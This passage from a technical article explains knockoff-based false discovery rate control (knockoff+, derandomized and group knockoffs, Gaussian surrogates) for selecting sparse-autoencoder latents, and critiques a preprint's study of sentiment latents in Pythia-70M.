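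The actual rule chooses τ after looking at the data, so it could favor thresholds where the ratio is high. Barber and Candès rule this out by tracking the ratio as the threshold rises from zero and latents drop out in order of |W|. Suppose three positive and one negative null latents remain, so the ratio is 3/(1 + 1) = 3/2. The next null latent to drop out is equally likely to be any of the four. With probability 3/4 it is positive and the ratio falls to 2/(1 + 1) = 1, and with probability 1/4 it is negative and the ratio rises to 3/(1 + 0) = 3, so the average is still 3/2. In general, the expected ratio never rises from one step to the next, so stopping at the first threshold that qualifies can't push its average above 1.

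The proof makes no assumption about how the label depends on the latents, and it holds for any number of texts. But it requires the texts to be independent, so token-level rows and templated prompts are a problem here, as they are for BH.

A variant called the knockoff rule omits the added 1. It controls a slightly modified FDR, in which the denominator of the FDP is R + 1/q instead of R. The difference matters when few latents are selected. In one simulation by Barber and Candès, where neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.9 and the procedure typically selected fewer than five variables, the knockoff rule had an FDR of 26.67% against a target of 20%.

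### What a negative W means

If 1,000 null latents have a nonzero W, about 500 should have a negative W. The rule uses these negative values only to estimate how many null latents have a positive W.

A null latent has a smaller coefficient than its knockoff half the time, so with hundreds of null latents, some will have strongly negative values by chance. Enkhbayar interprets these values as a sign that the latents encode patterns that mislead on the task, but the values don't support that conclusion. The knockoff has no information about the label that the original latents lack, so its larger coefficient doesn't indicate a defect in the original. A new set of knockoffs for the same texts could reverse the sign.

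A latent that adds information can also have a negative W, for instance when its effect is weak or its knockoff is very similar to it. The control count then overstates the number of false selections, which makes the rule stricter than necessary.

### The shortest possible list

Even if no latent has a negative W, the numerator of the estimate is 1. A list of R latents therefore has an estimated false share of at least 1/R, and knockoff+ can select it only if

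R ≥ 1/q

The shortest possible list has 5 latents at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 0.1, 20 at q = 0.05 and 100 at q = 0.01. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) calls this minimum the threshold phenomenon and notes that it applies even when several p-values are far below the Bonferroni threshold.

This is a serious limitation when a label depends on only a few latents. Suppose that six latents add information about the label and have the six largest values of W, and that all the others are null. At q = 0.1, knockoff+ can't select these six without at least four others. With probability 1/16, the next four latents by |W| all have positive W, and knockoff+ can then select ten latents, four of them false. Otherwise it almost always selects nothing. The average FDP is well below 10%, but the analyst nearly always gets either an empty list or one that is about 40% false.

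The knockoff+ list at q = 0.1 can therefore be empty even when there is strong evidence for as many as nine latents. Raising q to 0.2 lowers the minimum number of selections to five but weakens the guarantee, and the analyst has to choose q before seeing the results.

### Different draws give different lists

Generating knockoffs involves random numbers, so two analysts with the same texts, latents and code can select different latents. A small change in W can greatly change the selection. In the twelve-latent example, changing the smallest selected W from 1.2 to −1.2 would leave 5 as the only qualifying threshold and cut the list from ten latents to five.

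Candès and colleagues ran knockoffs ten times on genetic data from 4,913 people to look for clusters of genetic variants related to Crohn's disease. They used the rule without the added 1. Each run selected 18 clusters on average. In total, 38 different clusters appeared at least once, five of them in every run and eleven in only one. The guarantee applies to a single run, so it doesn't cover a list pooled from all ten runs, or one obtained by repeating the procedure until the list looks good.

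Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, combine many runs in a way that preserves FDR control. Their method uses e-values, non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most one. After a knockoff+ run on m latents, each selected latent gets the value

e = m / (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ)

and every other latent gets zero. In the twelve-latent example, the ten selected latents each get 12/2 = 6. The e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(q·k), and selects the top k latents. Here k = 10, since 12/(0.2 × 10) is also 6. Ren and Barber prove that e-BH always gives the same list as knockoff+ when applied to a single run.

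Strictly, one null latent's value can have an expectation above one. The coin-flip argument bounds only the expected sum of all the null latents' values, which is at most m, but this bound is enough for e-BH to control the FDR. The bound still holds when each latent's values are averaged over many runs, so the derandomized procedure generates many sets of knockoffs, averages the values and applies e-BH once. This amounts to a weighted vote in which a run counts for more if it has fewer latents on the negative side. The runs may use different knockoff generators or regression models, as long as each is valid.

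The individual runs should use a stricter target than the final list. Suppose there are 1,000 latents, 90 of them have very strong effects, and the final target is 10%. If each run also uses 10%, it selects all 90 plus about ten null latents, and gives each selected latent a value of about 1,000/10 = 100. The 90 are selected in every run, so their values average about 100, while the selected null latents vary between runs and their values average close to zero. But e-BH can select 90 latents only if each averages at least 1,000/(0.1 × 90) ≈ 111, so it selects none. With a target of 5% for each run, the 90 get values above 200 and e-BH selects them all. Ren and Barber found that half the final target worked well across their simulations.

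They also compared the two methods on HIV drug resistance data with 1,840 samples and 219 mutations. They ran each method 50 times, using 100 sets of knockoffs in each derandomized run. Derandomized knockoffs selected nearly every mutation either almost always or almost never, whereas ordinary knockoffs selected many of them only some of the time. Ordinary knockoffs made more discoveries on average, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that more of them were false. In simulations, derandomized knockoffs had similar power to ordinary knockoffs when effects were strong and somewhat less when effects were weak.

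Derandomizing doesn't remove the minimum list size. No latent's average value can exceed m, so e-BH still selects either at least 1/q latents or none. Derandomizing also can't remove the variation that comes from which texts were sampled.

### Choosing between BH and knockoffs

The table compares knockoffs with BH as analysts usually apply it to latents, with marginal p-values.

| | BH with marginal p-values | Knockoff+ |
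|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | marginal | conditional |
| What the method requires | valid p-values and a condition on their dependence | the joint distribution of the latents |
| Shortest nonempty list | 1 latent | 1/q latents |
| A latent that only echoes another | true discovery | false discovery |
| Repeating the analysis on the same data | same list, if the p-values are the same | list can change with the knockoff draw |

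Knockoffs and BH with marginal p-values test different null hypotheses, so a longer list of latents from one doesn't show that it is more powerful. Candès and colleagues counted a variable as a false discovery if it was associated with the outcome only through its correlation with other variables. By that definition, BH with marginal p-values quickly lost control of the FDR as correlations between variables increased. Marginal p-values test whether a variable is associated with the outcome at all, so this result doesn't show a fault in BH.

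Comparisons between knockoffs and BH are fairer when both methods test the same null hypothesis. Barber and Candès ran such a comparison with 3,000 samples and 1,000 nearly uncorrelated variables, 30 of which had real effects, at a target false discovery rate of 20%. BH used p-values from an ordinary regression on all the variables.

| Method | Real effects detected | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff+ | 61.5% | 15.1% |
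| BH | 48.9% | 18.7% |
| BH with the correction for arbitrary dependence | 19.1% | 2.2% |

BH caught up as the number of real effects rose toward 200. Knockoffs did better in the sparser settings partly because the L1-penalized regression relies on most effects being zero. Knockoffs can also outperform marginal tests because a joint regression accounts for variation in the label due to other variables. Candès and colleagues found that knockoffs had a considerable advantage over BH with marginal p-values when 60 of 6,000 independent variables had effects. They also note that BH can do better when only one variable matters, because the marginal model is then correct.

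BH has the clearer advantage when there are fewer than 1/q real effects to find. Knockoffs can also fail in large experiments that compare many treatments with one control group. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* cites a proof by Li and Fithian, in *Whiteout* (2021), that even Bonferroni is far more powerful in these experiments than the best possible version of the original knockoff method for linear regression.

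Near-duplicate SAE latents are a particular problem for knockoffs. If latents A and B have a correlation of 0.99, A's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.99 with B. Because A and its knockoff are both so close to B, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.99² − 1 ≈ 0.96. The regression can then barely distinguish A from its knockoff. If an SAE has 90 nearly identical latents for praise, BH may select all 90 and knockoff+ may select none, even though praise clearly predicts the label.

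Candès and colleagues faced the same problem with neighboring genetic variants, and grouped 377,749 of them into 71,145 clusters before running knockoffs on one representative of each. Applied to latents, this method would test whether a group of similar latents adds information beyond the other groups. That is often closer to what a researcher wants to know, but selecting a representative is then evidence for its group, not for that latent in particular.

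The analyst can also run BH on conditional p-values from the conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues also proposed. The test redraws one latent's activations many times from their distribution given the other latents, refits the regression each time, and counts how often the redrawn latent looks at least as important as the real one. In a simulation with 400 samples and 600 variables, the test had more power than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours. Each redraw can be used for only one latent, unlike a shuffle of the labels, so testing 32,768 latents with 9,999 redraws each would require fitting about 328 million regressions, compared with one for knockoffs.

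Both knockoffs and the conditional randomization test require the distribution of the latents. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, but an analyst can estimate it without labels. Candès and colleagues recommend their approach for problems with plentiful unlabeled data, which is the case for SAE latents because running the model on more texts provides more activations. The additional texts have to come from the same population as the labeled ones. Activations on web pages, for example, would give the wrong distribution for a study of film reviews.

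## What the Gaussian model of latents assumes and what happens when it is wrong

Analysts usually replace the latents' unknown joint distribution with a multivariate normal one, called the Gaussian surrogate, because generating knockoffs then requires only the latents' means and covariances. SAE latents are far from normally distributed, so these knockoffs are approximate and the proof of FDR control doesn't apply to them. Whether the FDR rises depends on how the latents relate to one another and to the label.

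### The Gaussian formula

Let Z be the column of m latent activations for one text, after subtracting each latent's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these standardized latents. Candès and colleagues generate the knockoffs as

Z̃ = Z − SΣ⁻¹Z + noise

The noise is multivariate normal with mean zero and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, where S is a diagonal matrix whose entries s₁, …, sₘ the analyst chooses.

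Entry j of Σ⁻¹Z is the gap between latent j and its best linear prediction from the other latents, divided by the variance of that gap. Subtracting SΣ⁻¹Z therefore moves each latent toward that prediction, and adding the noise restores the lost variance.

Suppose there are two latents with a correlation of 0.6. The best prediction of Z₁ is 0.6·Z₂, and the prediction error has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the analyst sets both entries of S to 0.64, the formula moves Z₁ all the way to its prediction:

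Z̃₁ = 0.6·Z₂ + noise with variance 0.64

This knockoff has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with Z₂, just like Z₁. Its correlation with Z₁ is 0.36. In general, the correlation between latent j and its knockoff is 1 − sⱼ, so a larger sⱼ gives a more distinct knockoff. But sⱼ has an upper limit, because 2Σ − S can't have a negative eigenvalue. If it did, some combination of the noise terms would need a negative variance.

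Swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves all the means and covariances unchanged. A multivariate normal distribution has no other parameters, so if the latents are jointly normal and Σ is correct, the whole distribution stays the same and the knockoffs are exact. For any other distribution, the formula matches only the first two moments, and Candès and colleagues call the result second-order knockoffs. Enkhbayar applies the formula to SAE latents and writes that the approach does not assume normality, which is true of model-X knockoffs in general but not of Gaussian ones.

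### Real latents are mostly zero

A ReLU latent is never negative, and it is exactly zero on every text where it doesn't fire. A latent that is 1 on 5% of texts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.218. If it is the only latent and s = 1, the formula gives an independent normal copy with the same mean and standard deviation. Zero is only 0.23 standard deviations below the mean, so the copy is negative on about 41% of texts. It is almost never exactly zero, and it reaches 1 on about seven texts in a million.

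Replacing the copy's negative values with zero doesn't fix this. The edited copy would be zero on 41% of texts instead of 95%, and its mean would no longer match, rising from 0.05 to about 0.11. A valid knockoff is easy to generate for a single latent like this one, since an independent draw that equals 1 with probability 5% has exactly the right distribution, but it is difficult to generate for hundreds of dependent latents.

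Latents that fire on most texts are closer to normal. Enkhbayar reports that, of the ten latents with the largest W in the sentiment study, seven fired on more than half of the texts, one on 28%, and two on 5% to 7%. All ten had passed a filter for high average activation, so they probably fire more often than most latents. The table describes an independent normal copy at four of these rates, assuming the latent has the same value whenever it fires. If the value varies, the copy is negative more often.

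| Texts on which the latent fires | Texts on which it is exactly zero | Texts on which a normal copy is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 41% |
| 28% | 72% | 27% |
| 66% | 34% | 8% |
| 74% | 26% | 4% |

When there are many latents, each knockoff is a weighted sum of real activations plus normal noise, so its distribution is somewhere between that of real latents and a normal distribution. The noise still removes the exact zeros.

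### How the mismatch can cause false discoveries

A Gaussian knockoff reproduces only linear relations between latents, because a normal distribution allows no other kind. This is a more serious problem than a distribution with the wrong shape, which doesn't necessarily make the knockoff a poor control.

An example that Candès and colleagues use for a different purpose shows the consequence. For simplicity, latent A is normally distributed. Latent B is 1 when A is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the log-odds of a positive label are A + B. B's conditional null is true because A determines B. A valid knockoff of B would need the same relation to A, so it would be identical to B, and B's W would be zero.

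The Gaussian surrogate includes only the correlation between A and B, which is about 0.8, so it allows a knockoff of B whose correlation with B is only about 0.6. With enough texts, a logistic regression will give B a coefficient near 1 and its knockoff a coefficient near 0. B's W is then almost always positive, although the proof of FDR control requires it to be equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose an SAE had 20 such pairs and all 40 latents had large positive W. At a target FDR of 10%, knockoff+ would select all 40, half of them would be false discoveries, and more data would make this outcome more certain.

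Real latents could be related in this way. For example, one might activate in proportion to how strongly a review praises a film, while another activates at a fixed level for any praise.

### A bound on the inflation

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, bound how much a wrong distribution can raise the FDR. Take one text and one null latent j, with original value a and knockoff value b. Let P be the true distribution of latent j given the other latents on that text, and Q the distribution that the analyst assumed. If P and Q differ, an observer may be able to guess which of the two values is the original. The log-odds in favor of the actual arrangement over the swapped one are

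log [ P(a)·Q(b) / (Q(a)·P(b)) ]

Summing this over all the texts gives a quantity that Barber and colleagues call the observed KL divergence, KLⱼ for short, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If P and Q are the same, every term is zero. Barber and colleagues prove that for knockoff+ and any ε ≥ 0,

FDR ≤ q·e^ε + P(KLⱼ > ε for at least one null latent)

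If KLⱼ is at most ε, the data are at most e^ε times as likely as the same data with latent j and its knockoff swapped. For ε = 0.2, a null latent has at most about a 55% chance of a positive W, instead of 50%. If every null latent meets that limit, the FDR is at most 12.2% for a target of 10%. If a few null latents have bad knockoffs, the bound still applies to false discoveries among the others.

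The requirement is strict because the log-odds add up over texts. Suppose they never exceed δ on any one text. With 4,000 texts and 500 latents, the theory guarantees that every KLⱼ stays below 0.2 with high probability only if δ is at most about 0.0006. The assumed probabilities would have to be almost exactly right, and more labeled texts would make the requirement stricter.

Estimating the covariance matrix is a smaller problem. If the latents really were jointly normal, and each had a direct relation to at most r others, the bound would stay near q as long as the number of unlabeled texts was much larger than

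(labeled texts) × r × (log m)²

For 1,000 labeled texts, 500 latents and r = 10, that is roughly 390,000 unlabeled texts, which a language model can process easily. But unlabeled texts can't make a normal distribution fit latents that aren't normally distributed.

The bound does not usefully limit the FDR for sparse latents. Barber and colleagues assume that P and Q allow the same set of values. This assumption fails when P puts most of its probability on zero and Q puts none there. Extending the formula to this case wouldn't help. If one column contains 0 and the other −0.13, the column with 0 must be the original, so the log-odds are infinite and the bound is no better than FDR ≤ 1.

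The FDR can still be far below 1, because the bound covers every possible way of computing W, including ones designed to exploit defects in the knockoffs. Barber and colleagues also prove a converse. When KLⱼ is large, some selection procedure has an FDR of exactly q under the assumed distribution but approaching 2q under the true one. That procedure was built for the proof, and nobody would use it to select latents.

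### Why Gaussian knockoffs often work anyway

The usual W is based on regression coefficients, which depend largely on means and covariances. A latent's Gaussian copy reproduces both, so W is largely insensitive to the other differences between the latent and its copy, even though they are obvious in the full columns of data.

Suppose we have 4,000 texts, half of them positive, and a latent unrelated to the label has a value of 1 on 200 of them. The difference between its total activation on positive and negative texts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 14. The difference for an independent Gaussian copy has the same standard deviation, and both are close to normally distributed because they are sums over many texts. A score based on this difference is therefore higher for the latent than for its copy about half the time, as it should be. The argument is weaker for a latent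 that fires on only six texts, because its total can take only a few values. Barber and colleagues describe the general idea but leave a theory for particular scores, such as L1-penalized coefficients, to later work.

Simulations by Candès and colleagues support the defense. In one, with 800 samples and 1,500 normal variables, they generated knockoffs from increasingly inaccurate estimates of the covariance matrix. An estimate with a relative error of nearly 50% gave almost the same power and FDR as the true matrix. With an error of nearly 100%, power and FDR were only slightly lower. The FDR never exceeded its 10% target.

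Another simulation is closer to SAE latents. Candès and colleagues took real genetic data, in which every variable is 0, 1 or 2, and simulated labels that depended on 60 of the variables. Second-order knockoffs controlled the FDR whether the effects were weak or strong. The researchers then distorted the covariance estimate so much that the average correlation varied by a factor of about 13, and still found no significant violation. But they generated the labels from a logistic regression on the genetic variables themselves, so no null variable could act as a proxy for another variable's nonlinear effect, as B does for A. The variables were also less correlated than the raw genotypes, because the researchers ran knockoffs on only one representative per cluster.

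Barber and colleagues, however, cite examples with heavy-tailed variables in which matching the first two moments wasn't enough to control the FDR. In *When knockoffs fail*, Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024) tested Gaussian knockoffs on simulated data and on brain-imaging data with simulated outcomes. They found that the knockoffs often weren't exchangeable with the originals in common settings, especially when the variables depended strongly on one another. This led to what they call a "massive inflation of false positives".

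The defense is therefore most convincing when the label depends on the latents in a roughly linear way and the latents depend only moderately on one another. Neither condition is guaranteed for an SAE. The same concern applies to other methods that summarize latents by their covariances, such as the Gaussian-transport importance scores that Guo and colleagues use.

### One near-duplicate pair can weaken every knockoff

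Even if the latents were normal, the analyst would still have to choose s₁, …, sₘ. The simplest choice is the equicorrelated construction, which gives every standardized latent the same value:

s = the smaller of 1 and 2λ

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the smallest variance that any weighted sum of the latents can have when the squared weights add up to 1. If two latents have a correlation of 0.99, their difference, scaled in this way, has a variance of 0.01. Then λ is at most 0.01 and s is at most 0.02, so every latent, including those unrelated to the pair, has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff.

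The regression can distinguish a latent from its knockoff only by their difference, which has variance 2s. Reducing s from 1 to 0.02 makes that variance 50 times smaller, so the analyst needs roughly 50 times as many texts for the same precision. Candès and colleagues warn that λ tends to be extremely small when there are many variables, which gives equicorrelated knockoffs very low power. The construction remains common, and Liao and colleagues use it in their 2026 work on neural networks.

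Too few texts have a similar effect. For 500 uncorrelated normal variables and 1,000 texts, the true λ is 1, but random matrix theory puts the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix near

(1 − √(500/1,000))² ≈ 0.09

so s falls to about 0.17, and each variable has an estimated correlation of 0.83 with its knockoff. With fewer texts than latents, the estimated λ is exactly zero and every knockoff is identical to its original. This is why bad covariance estimates made Candès and colleagues' procedure more cautious instead of raising its FDR.

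Another option is to choose a separate sⱼ for each latent, as close to 1 as the constraint allows. If the only correlated latents are the pair above, those two get 0.02 and all the others get 1. Finding the best values requires solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that takes too much computation when there are many latents. Candès and colleagues therefore approximate Σ by separate blocks of related variables, solve a small program for each block, and shrink all the sⱼ by a common factor until they satisfy the constraint for the full matrix. Choosing separate values helps latents outside a cluster of near-duplicates, but the near-duplicates still have weak knockoffs.

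### Latents that the others almost determine

An SAE has more latents than the activation vector has entries, so its latents can't vary independently. Before the ReLU, each latent is a linear function of the vector's n entries. If n = 512, the pre-ReLU values of 512 latents are normally enough to calculate the activation vector, and therefore every other latent.

The ReLU removes part of this information. If 50 latents fire on a token, they give 50 equations for the 512 unknown numbers, but we know only that each inactive latent's pre-ReLU value was zero or below. The other latents therefore constrain a latent's value but may not determine it. Max-pooling weakens the relation further because different latents can reach their maxima on different tokens.

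If the other latents determine a latent exactly, its conditional null is true even if none of them duplicates it. Candès and colleagues give an example with three variables, where the third is the difference between the first two and the outcome depends on the sum of the first two. Any two of the variables determine that sum, so the remaining one adds nothing, and all three are null even though together they predict the outcome. A latent for general praise might come close to this if there are also separate latents for praise of the acting and of the plot.

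When the other latents nearly determine a latent, the conditional null can still be false, but it is hard to reject. If the others linearly predict 99% of the latent's variance, a test can use only the remaining 1% to detect whether the latent adds information. Detecting a coefficient of a given size then takes about 100 times as many texts as it would if the others didn't predict the latent at all. No choice of knockoffs avoids this, because it follows from the null hypothesis itself.

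The model may still rely heavily on such a latent, so its absence from a knockoff+ list is weak evidence of how the model uses it. Testing only a few hundred latents reduces the redundancy but also changes which conditional nulls are true.

### Checking the knockoffs

Blain and colleagues propose checking exchangeability with a classifier. The analyst takes the table of latents and knockoffs, swaps some latents with their knockoffs in half of the rows, and trains a classifier to recognize the swapped rows. If the knockoffs are valid, no classifier can do better than 50% on new rows, so higher accuracy shows that they aren't valid. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that they are valid, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

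Gaussian knockoffs of sparse latents will fail this test by a wide margin, since a classifier can identify the real column by its exact zeros. A failure doesn't measure how much the FDR has risen, because W may not be sensitive to the same difference.

A more informative check is to simulate the label and keep the real latents, as Candès and colleagues did with genetic data. The analyst picks perhaps 50 latents, generates labels that depend only on those, runs the whole knockoff procedure and counts the false discoveries. Averaging the false discovery proportion over many repetitions estimates the FDR for that kind of label. Some of the simulated labels should depend on whether a latent fires and others on how strongly, since Gaussian knockoffs are most likely to fail when effects are nonlinear. Shuffling the real labels removes every association with the label, so it can't replace this check.

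Passing such a check is good evidence for the kinds of label the analyst simulated, but the check can't cover every way a real label might depend on the latents.

### Other ways to generate knockoffs

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020) that no method can avoid assumptions entirely. For continuous variables, if a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time under every distribution, it also has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is false. Roughly, this is because the conditioning variables could carry the relevant information in detail too fine for any finite sample to reveal, such as in distant decimal places. Analysts can therefore choose only what to make assumptions about. Model-X knockoffs rely on assumptions about the distribution of the latents, while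 ordinary regression p-values rely on assumptions about how the label depends on the latents.

Candès and colleagues give an exact method for generating knockoffs when the latents' joint distribution is known. It generates them one at a time, drawing each from the distribution of its latent given all the other latents and the knockoffs generated so far. This distribution changes at every step and usually has no simple formula. Metropolized knockoffs, developed by Stephen Bates and colleagues, replace each exact draw with a proposed value that the algorithm accepts or rejects. They require only a formula for the joint density up to a constant, but nobody has one for SAE latents. The computation is also manageable only if each latent depends directly on a few others.

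Mixture models treat the latents as drawn from one of several normal distributions, such as one per topic. They can represent some nonlinear relations, but the values they produce are still almost never exactly zero. A model that handled zeros properly would need the probability of every combination of firing and silent latents, and 500 latents have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Geneticists have fast exact algorithms for hidden Markov models, in which dependence follows the order of variants along a chromosome, but SAE latents have no such order.

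Deep generative knockoffs are copies produced by a neural network trained to give them the right dependence. Barber and colleagues describe them as extremely effective in experiments, but Blain and colleagues object that such networks need very large samples when there are many variables. This is less of a problem for SAE latents than for brain scans, because unlabeled activations are plentiful. The method also requires training and checking another network, and there is no proof that the knockoffs it produces are exchangeable.

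To address this, Blain and colleagues build a predictor of each variable from all the others and use it to generate the knockoffs. The approach restored error control in their simulated and semi-simulated experiments. It requires a separate predictor for every latent, although they offer a variant that needs less computation. A flexible predictor could represent the relation between A and B above, but if the method only adds continuous noise to a predicted average, the knockoffs will still lack exact zeros.

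*Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (Huang and Janson, 2019) preserves the exact guarantee when the analyst knows the family of distributions but not its parameters. For normal variables, this removes the need to know Σ, but it doesn't help when the variables aren't normal.

*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that the conditional randomization test needs only the distribution of each latent given the others, whereas knockoffs must be exchangeable with the originals as a whole set. The test's copies are therefore easier to generate, but it requires the extra computation already described. The paper also warns against training a classifier on the original latents alone and then measuring how much worse it does when a knockoff replaces one of them. This comparison isn't symmetric because the classifier has seen only the originals, so a null latent's W is no longer equally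 likely to be positive or negative.

### Testing groups of latents

An analyst can use group knockoffs to test all the members of each group of near-duplicates together, instead of testing one representative. Exchangeability then only has to hold when a whole group is swapped with its knockoffs.

In the Gaussian formula, S no longer has to be diagonal and can have a block of nonzero entries for each group. In the earlier example of two latents with a correlation of 0.99 that are unrelated to the rest, each latent can have an s of at most 0.02 when treated individually. When the two are grouped, their block of S can equal their covariance matrix, which makes the pair of knockoffs independent of the original pair. The two knockoffs still have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, as they should, but the regression can easily distinguish the real pair from the synthetic one.

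The analyst has to define the groups without using the labels of the texts in the test. Candès and colleagues clustered genetic variants at a correlation cutoff of 0.5, then used 20% of the samples and their labels to choose the variant with the strongest association as each cluster's representative. Testing a whole group removes the need for a representative and retains the information in the other members, but it doesn't change how the surrogate treats zeros and nonlinear relations between groups.

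*Split Group Knockoffs*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, applies group-level FDR control to language models, but its groups contain transformed model parameters instead of SAE latents. It audited where models' behavior differed and found that disagreement was concentrated in subjects that require more complex reasoning.

Group-level control applies to the share of selected groups that are false, and the minimum list size also counts groups instead of latents.

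## The knockoff study of sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar released the preprint in November 2025 and presents it as the first application of model-X knockoffs to interpretability. The analysis selected 129 of 512 latents as related to the sentiment of film reviews, at a target FDR of 10%. The reported numbers support a weaker conclusion than the preprint's, and some of them contradict each other.

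### What Enkhbayar did

Pythia-70M is a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar used a public SAE for its residual stream at the output of layer 3. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The texts were 4,096 film-review excerpts, labeled positive or negative, from the training split of SST-2.

Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents with the highest mean activation over these items, generated equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs for them, and fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. Enkhbayar then used the knockoff+ rule to set the threshold.

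| Setting or result | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix (ridge) | 0.002 |
| Upper limit on s | 0.95 |
| Regression | logistic with an L1 penalty, C = 1 |
| Target FDR | 10% |
| Random seeds | one |
| Range of W | −0.445 to 1.553 |
| Latents with positive W | 332 of 512 |
| Threshold | 0.158 |
| Latents selected | 129 |

Enkhbayar mistakenly gives the SAE's expansion factor, the number of latents per dimension of the residual stream, as 8, but this does not affect the selection. The stream has 512 dimensions, so a factor of 8 would give only 4,096 latents. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses the same SAE release and gives the factor as 64, which makes 32,768 latents. Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM*, the entry for the release's layer 1 SAE, also lists 32,768.

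The design has real strengths. Enkhbayar names an error rate and a target for it, which few searches for latents do. The filter for high activation ignores the labels, so it can't favor latents that happen to match them, and it doesn't by itself invalidate the FDR guarantee. (Choosing the 512 on separate unlabeled texts would be cleaner still, because the filter used the original activations from the tested items and had no knockoffs to treat the same way.)

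A selected latent adds information beyond the other 511 that passed the filter, but one of the 32,256 latents the filter discarded might have made it redundant. Enkhbayar writes that the filter favors latents that are "both active and discriminative", but it never uses the labels, so it can't favor discriminative latents. It probably disfavors some that fire rarely. A latent that fires with a strength of 3 on 1% of items has a mean activation of 0.03, less than a third of the lowest value among the ten top-ranked latents.

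### What the threshold implies about the counts

Enkhbayar doesn't report how many latents had strongly negative values, but the selection rule determines the number. Knockoff+ accepts a threshold of 0.158 only if

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −0.158) / 129 ≤ 0.1

so at most 11 latents had W at or below −0.158. Unless there were exact ties, the number was exactly 11. The rule takes the smallest threshold that qualifies, so the next smaller one must have failed. A further positive latent would have lowered the ratio, so the next latent in order of |W| was negative. With ten or fewer negative latents before it, the ratio would still have been at most 12/129 and the threshold would have qualified. The estimated false share of the list is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

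The split of 129 to 11 is the best evidence in the study. If every latent were null and the knockoffs were valid, about 70 of these 140 latents would be positive and 70 negative, and the actual split is ten standard deviations from that. The real latents clearly outperformed their knockoffs, either because they carry information about sentiment, because the Gaussian knockoffs were weak competitors, or both. The split alone can't show how much each contributed.

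Enkhbayar suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the 10% is only an average, and a rough calculation shows that a single list could easily exceed it. Suppose the knockoffs are valid and all the latents with strongly negative W are null. In decreasing order of |W|, the list ends just before the twelfth latent with negative W. The number of null latents with positive W up to that point behaves like the number of heads before the twelfth tail when tossing a fair coin. It averages 12, but the chance of 13 or more, which would be over 10% of the list, is about 42%. The chance of 20 or more, over 15% of the list, is about 7%. This calculation ignores that the stopping point depends on the data, and the count would be lower if some of the negative latents weren't null. Even so, it would be unsafe to promise that at most 12 of these 129 latents are false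 discoveries.

### The separation comes partly from the cut

Enkhbayar reports, as evidence of genuine signal, that the selected latents had a mean W 5.40 times the mean |W| of the rejected ones. The preprint also gives a Cohen's d of 1.79, meaning that the two groups' mean W differed by 1.79 typical standard deviations. But W determined which latents were selected, and the top quarter of any list of numbers will be higher than the rest, even if the numbers are only noise.

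The table shows the size of the gap under pure noise, calculated by applying the same formulas to the top 25.2% of values from two distributions centered on zero.

| Source of the W values | Ratio of means | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| The study | 5.40 | 1.79 |
| Normal noise | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Double-exponential noise, which has heavier tails | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Cohen's d is lower in the study than it would be for noise, because the selected values of W vary so much, so it provides no evidence of signal. The ratio is higher than for either kind of noise, which fits the long positive tail in the data, but its value under noise depends on the shape of the distribution. Enkhbayar compares it with a "typical threshold" of 2 to 3 but cites no source, and applying a cutoff to normal noise already gives a ratio at the bottom of that range. The count of 129 against 11 is better evidence of signal because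 it compares latents with controls.

### The rejected latents aren't noise

The preprint's broadest claim is that about 25% of highly active latents carry information about the task, while 75% are noise or spurious correlations. These percentages are the shares of latents that knockoff+ did and didn't select. But failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, and the study's own counts suggest that many of the unselected latents were informative.

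If the knockoffs were valid, null latents would have positive and negative W equally often, so any surplus of positive values would come from latents that add information. There were 332 positive values and at most 180 negative ones, a surplus of at least 152. Chance variation in the signs of the null latents gives this surplus a standard deviation of up to about 19. An estimated 152 or more of the 512 latents, at least 30%, therefore added information. The selected list would include only about 117 of them, after subtracting its estimated 12 false discoveries. The true number of informative latents could be higher, because they can also have negative W.

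This estimate is for the conditional null, and many more latents could be associated with sentiment. Enkhbayar defines null latents as those with "no true association with Y", which is close to the marginal null, but knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about sentiment beyond the other 511. A latent that isn't selected may therefore still be strongly associated with positive reviews, and the study doesn't justify calling it noise.

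Enkhbayar also concludes that naive approaches "will be dominated by false positives". The naive approach here is to treat every active latent as meaningful, which is a very weak baseline. The study does not include ranking by correlation or an uncorrected test, so it does not estimate how many false positives those methods would have produced on the same data.

The claim about negative values has a similar problem. Latent 12340 had the lowest W, −0.445, and Enkhbayar describes such latents as actively misleading patterns that correlation-based methods would have selected. The preprint doesn't report their correlations with the label. Chance alone can make a null latent's W strongly negative, so the claim needs to be tested with new knockoffs. If a latent really misled the classifier, its W should stay negative from one draw to the next.

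### What the top-ranked latents show

Enkhbayar lists the ten latents with the largest W. The last column of this table shows each latent's average activation when it fires, which is its mean activation divided by the share of items on which it fires.

| Latent | W | Share of items on which it fires | Mean activation | Average strength when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
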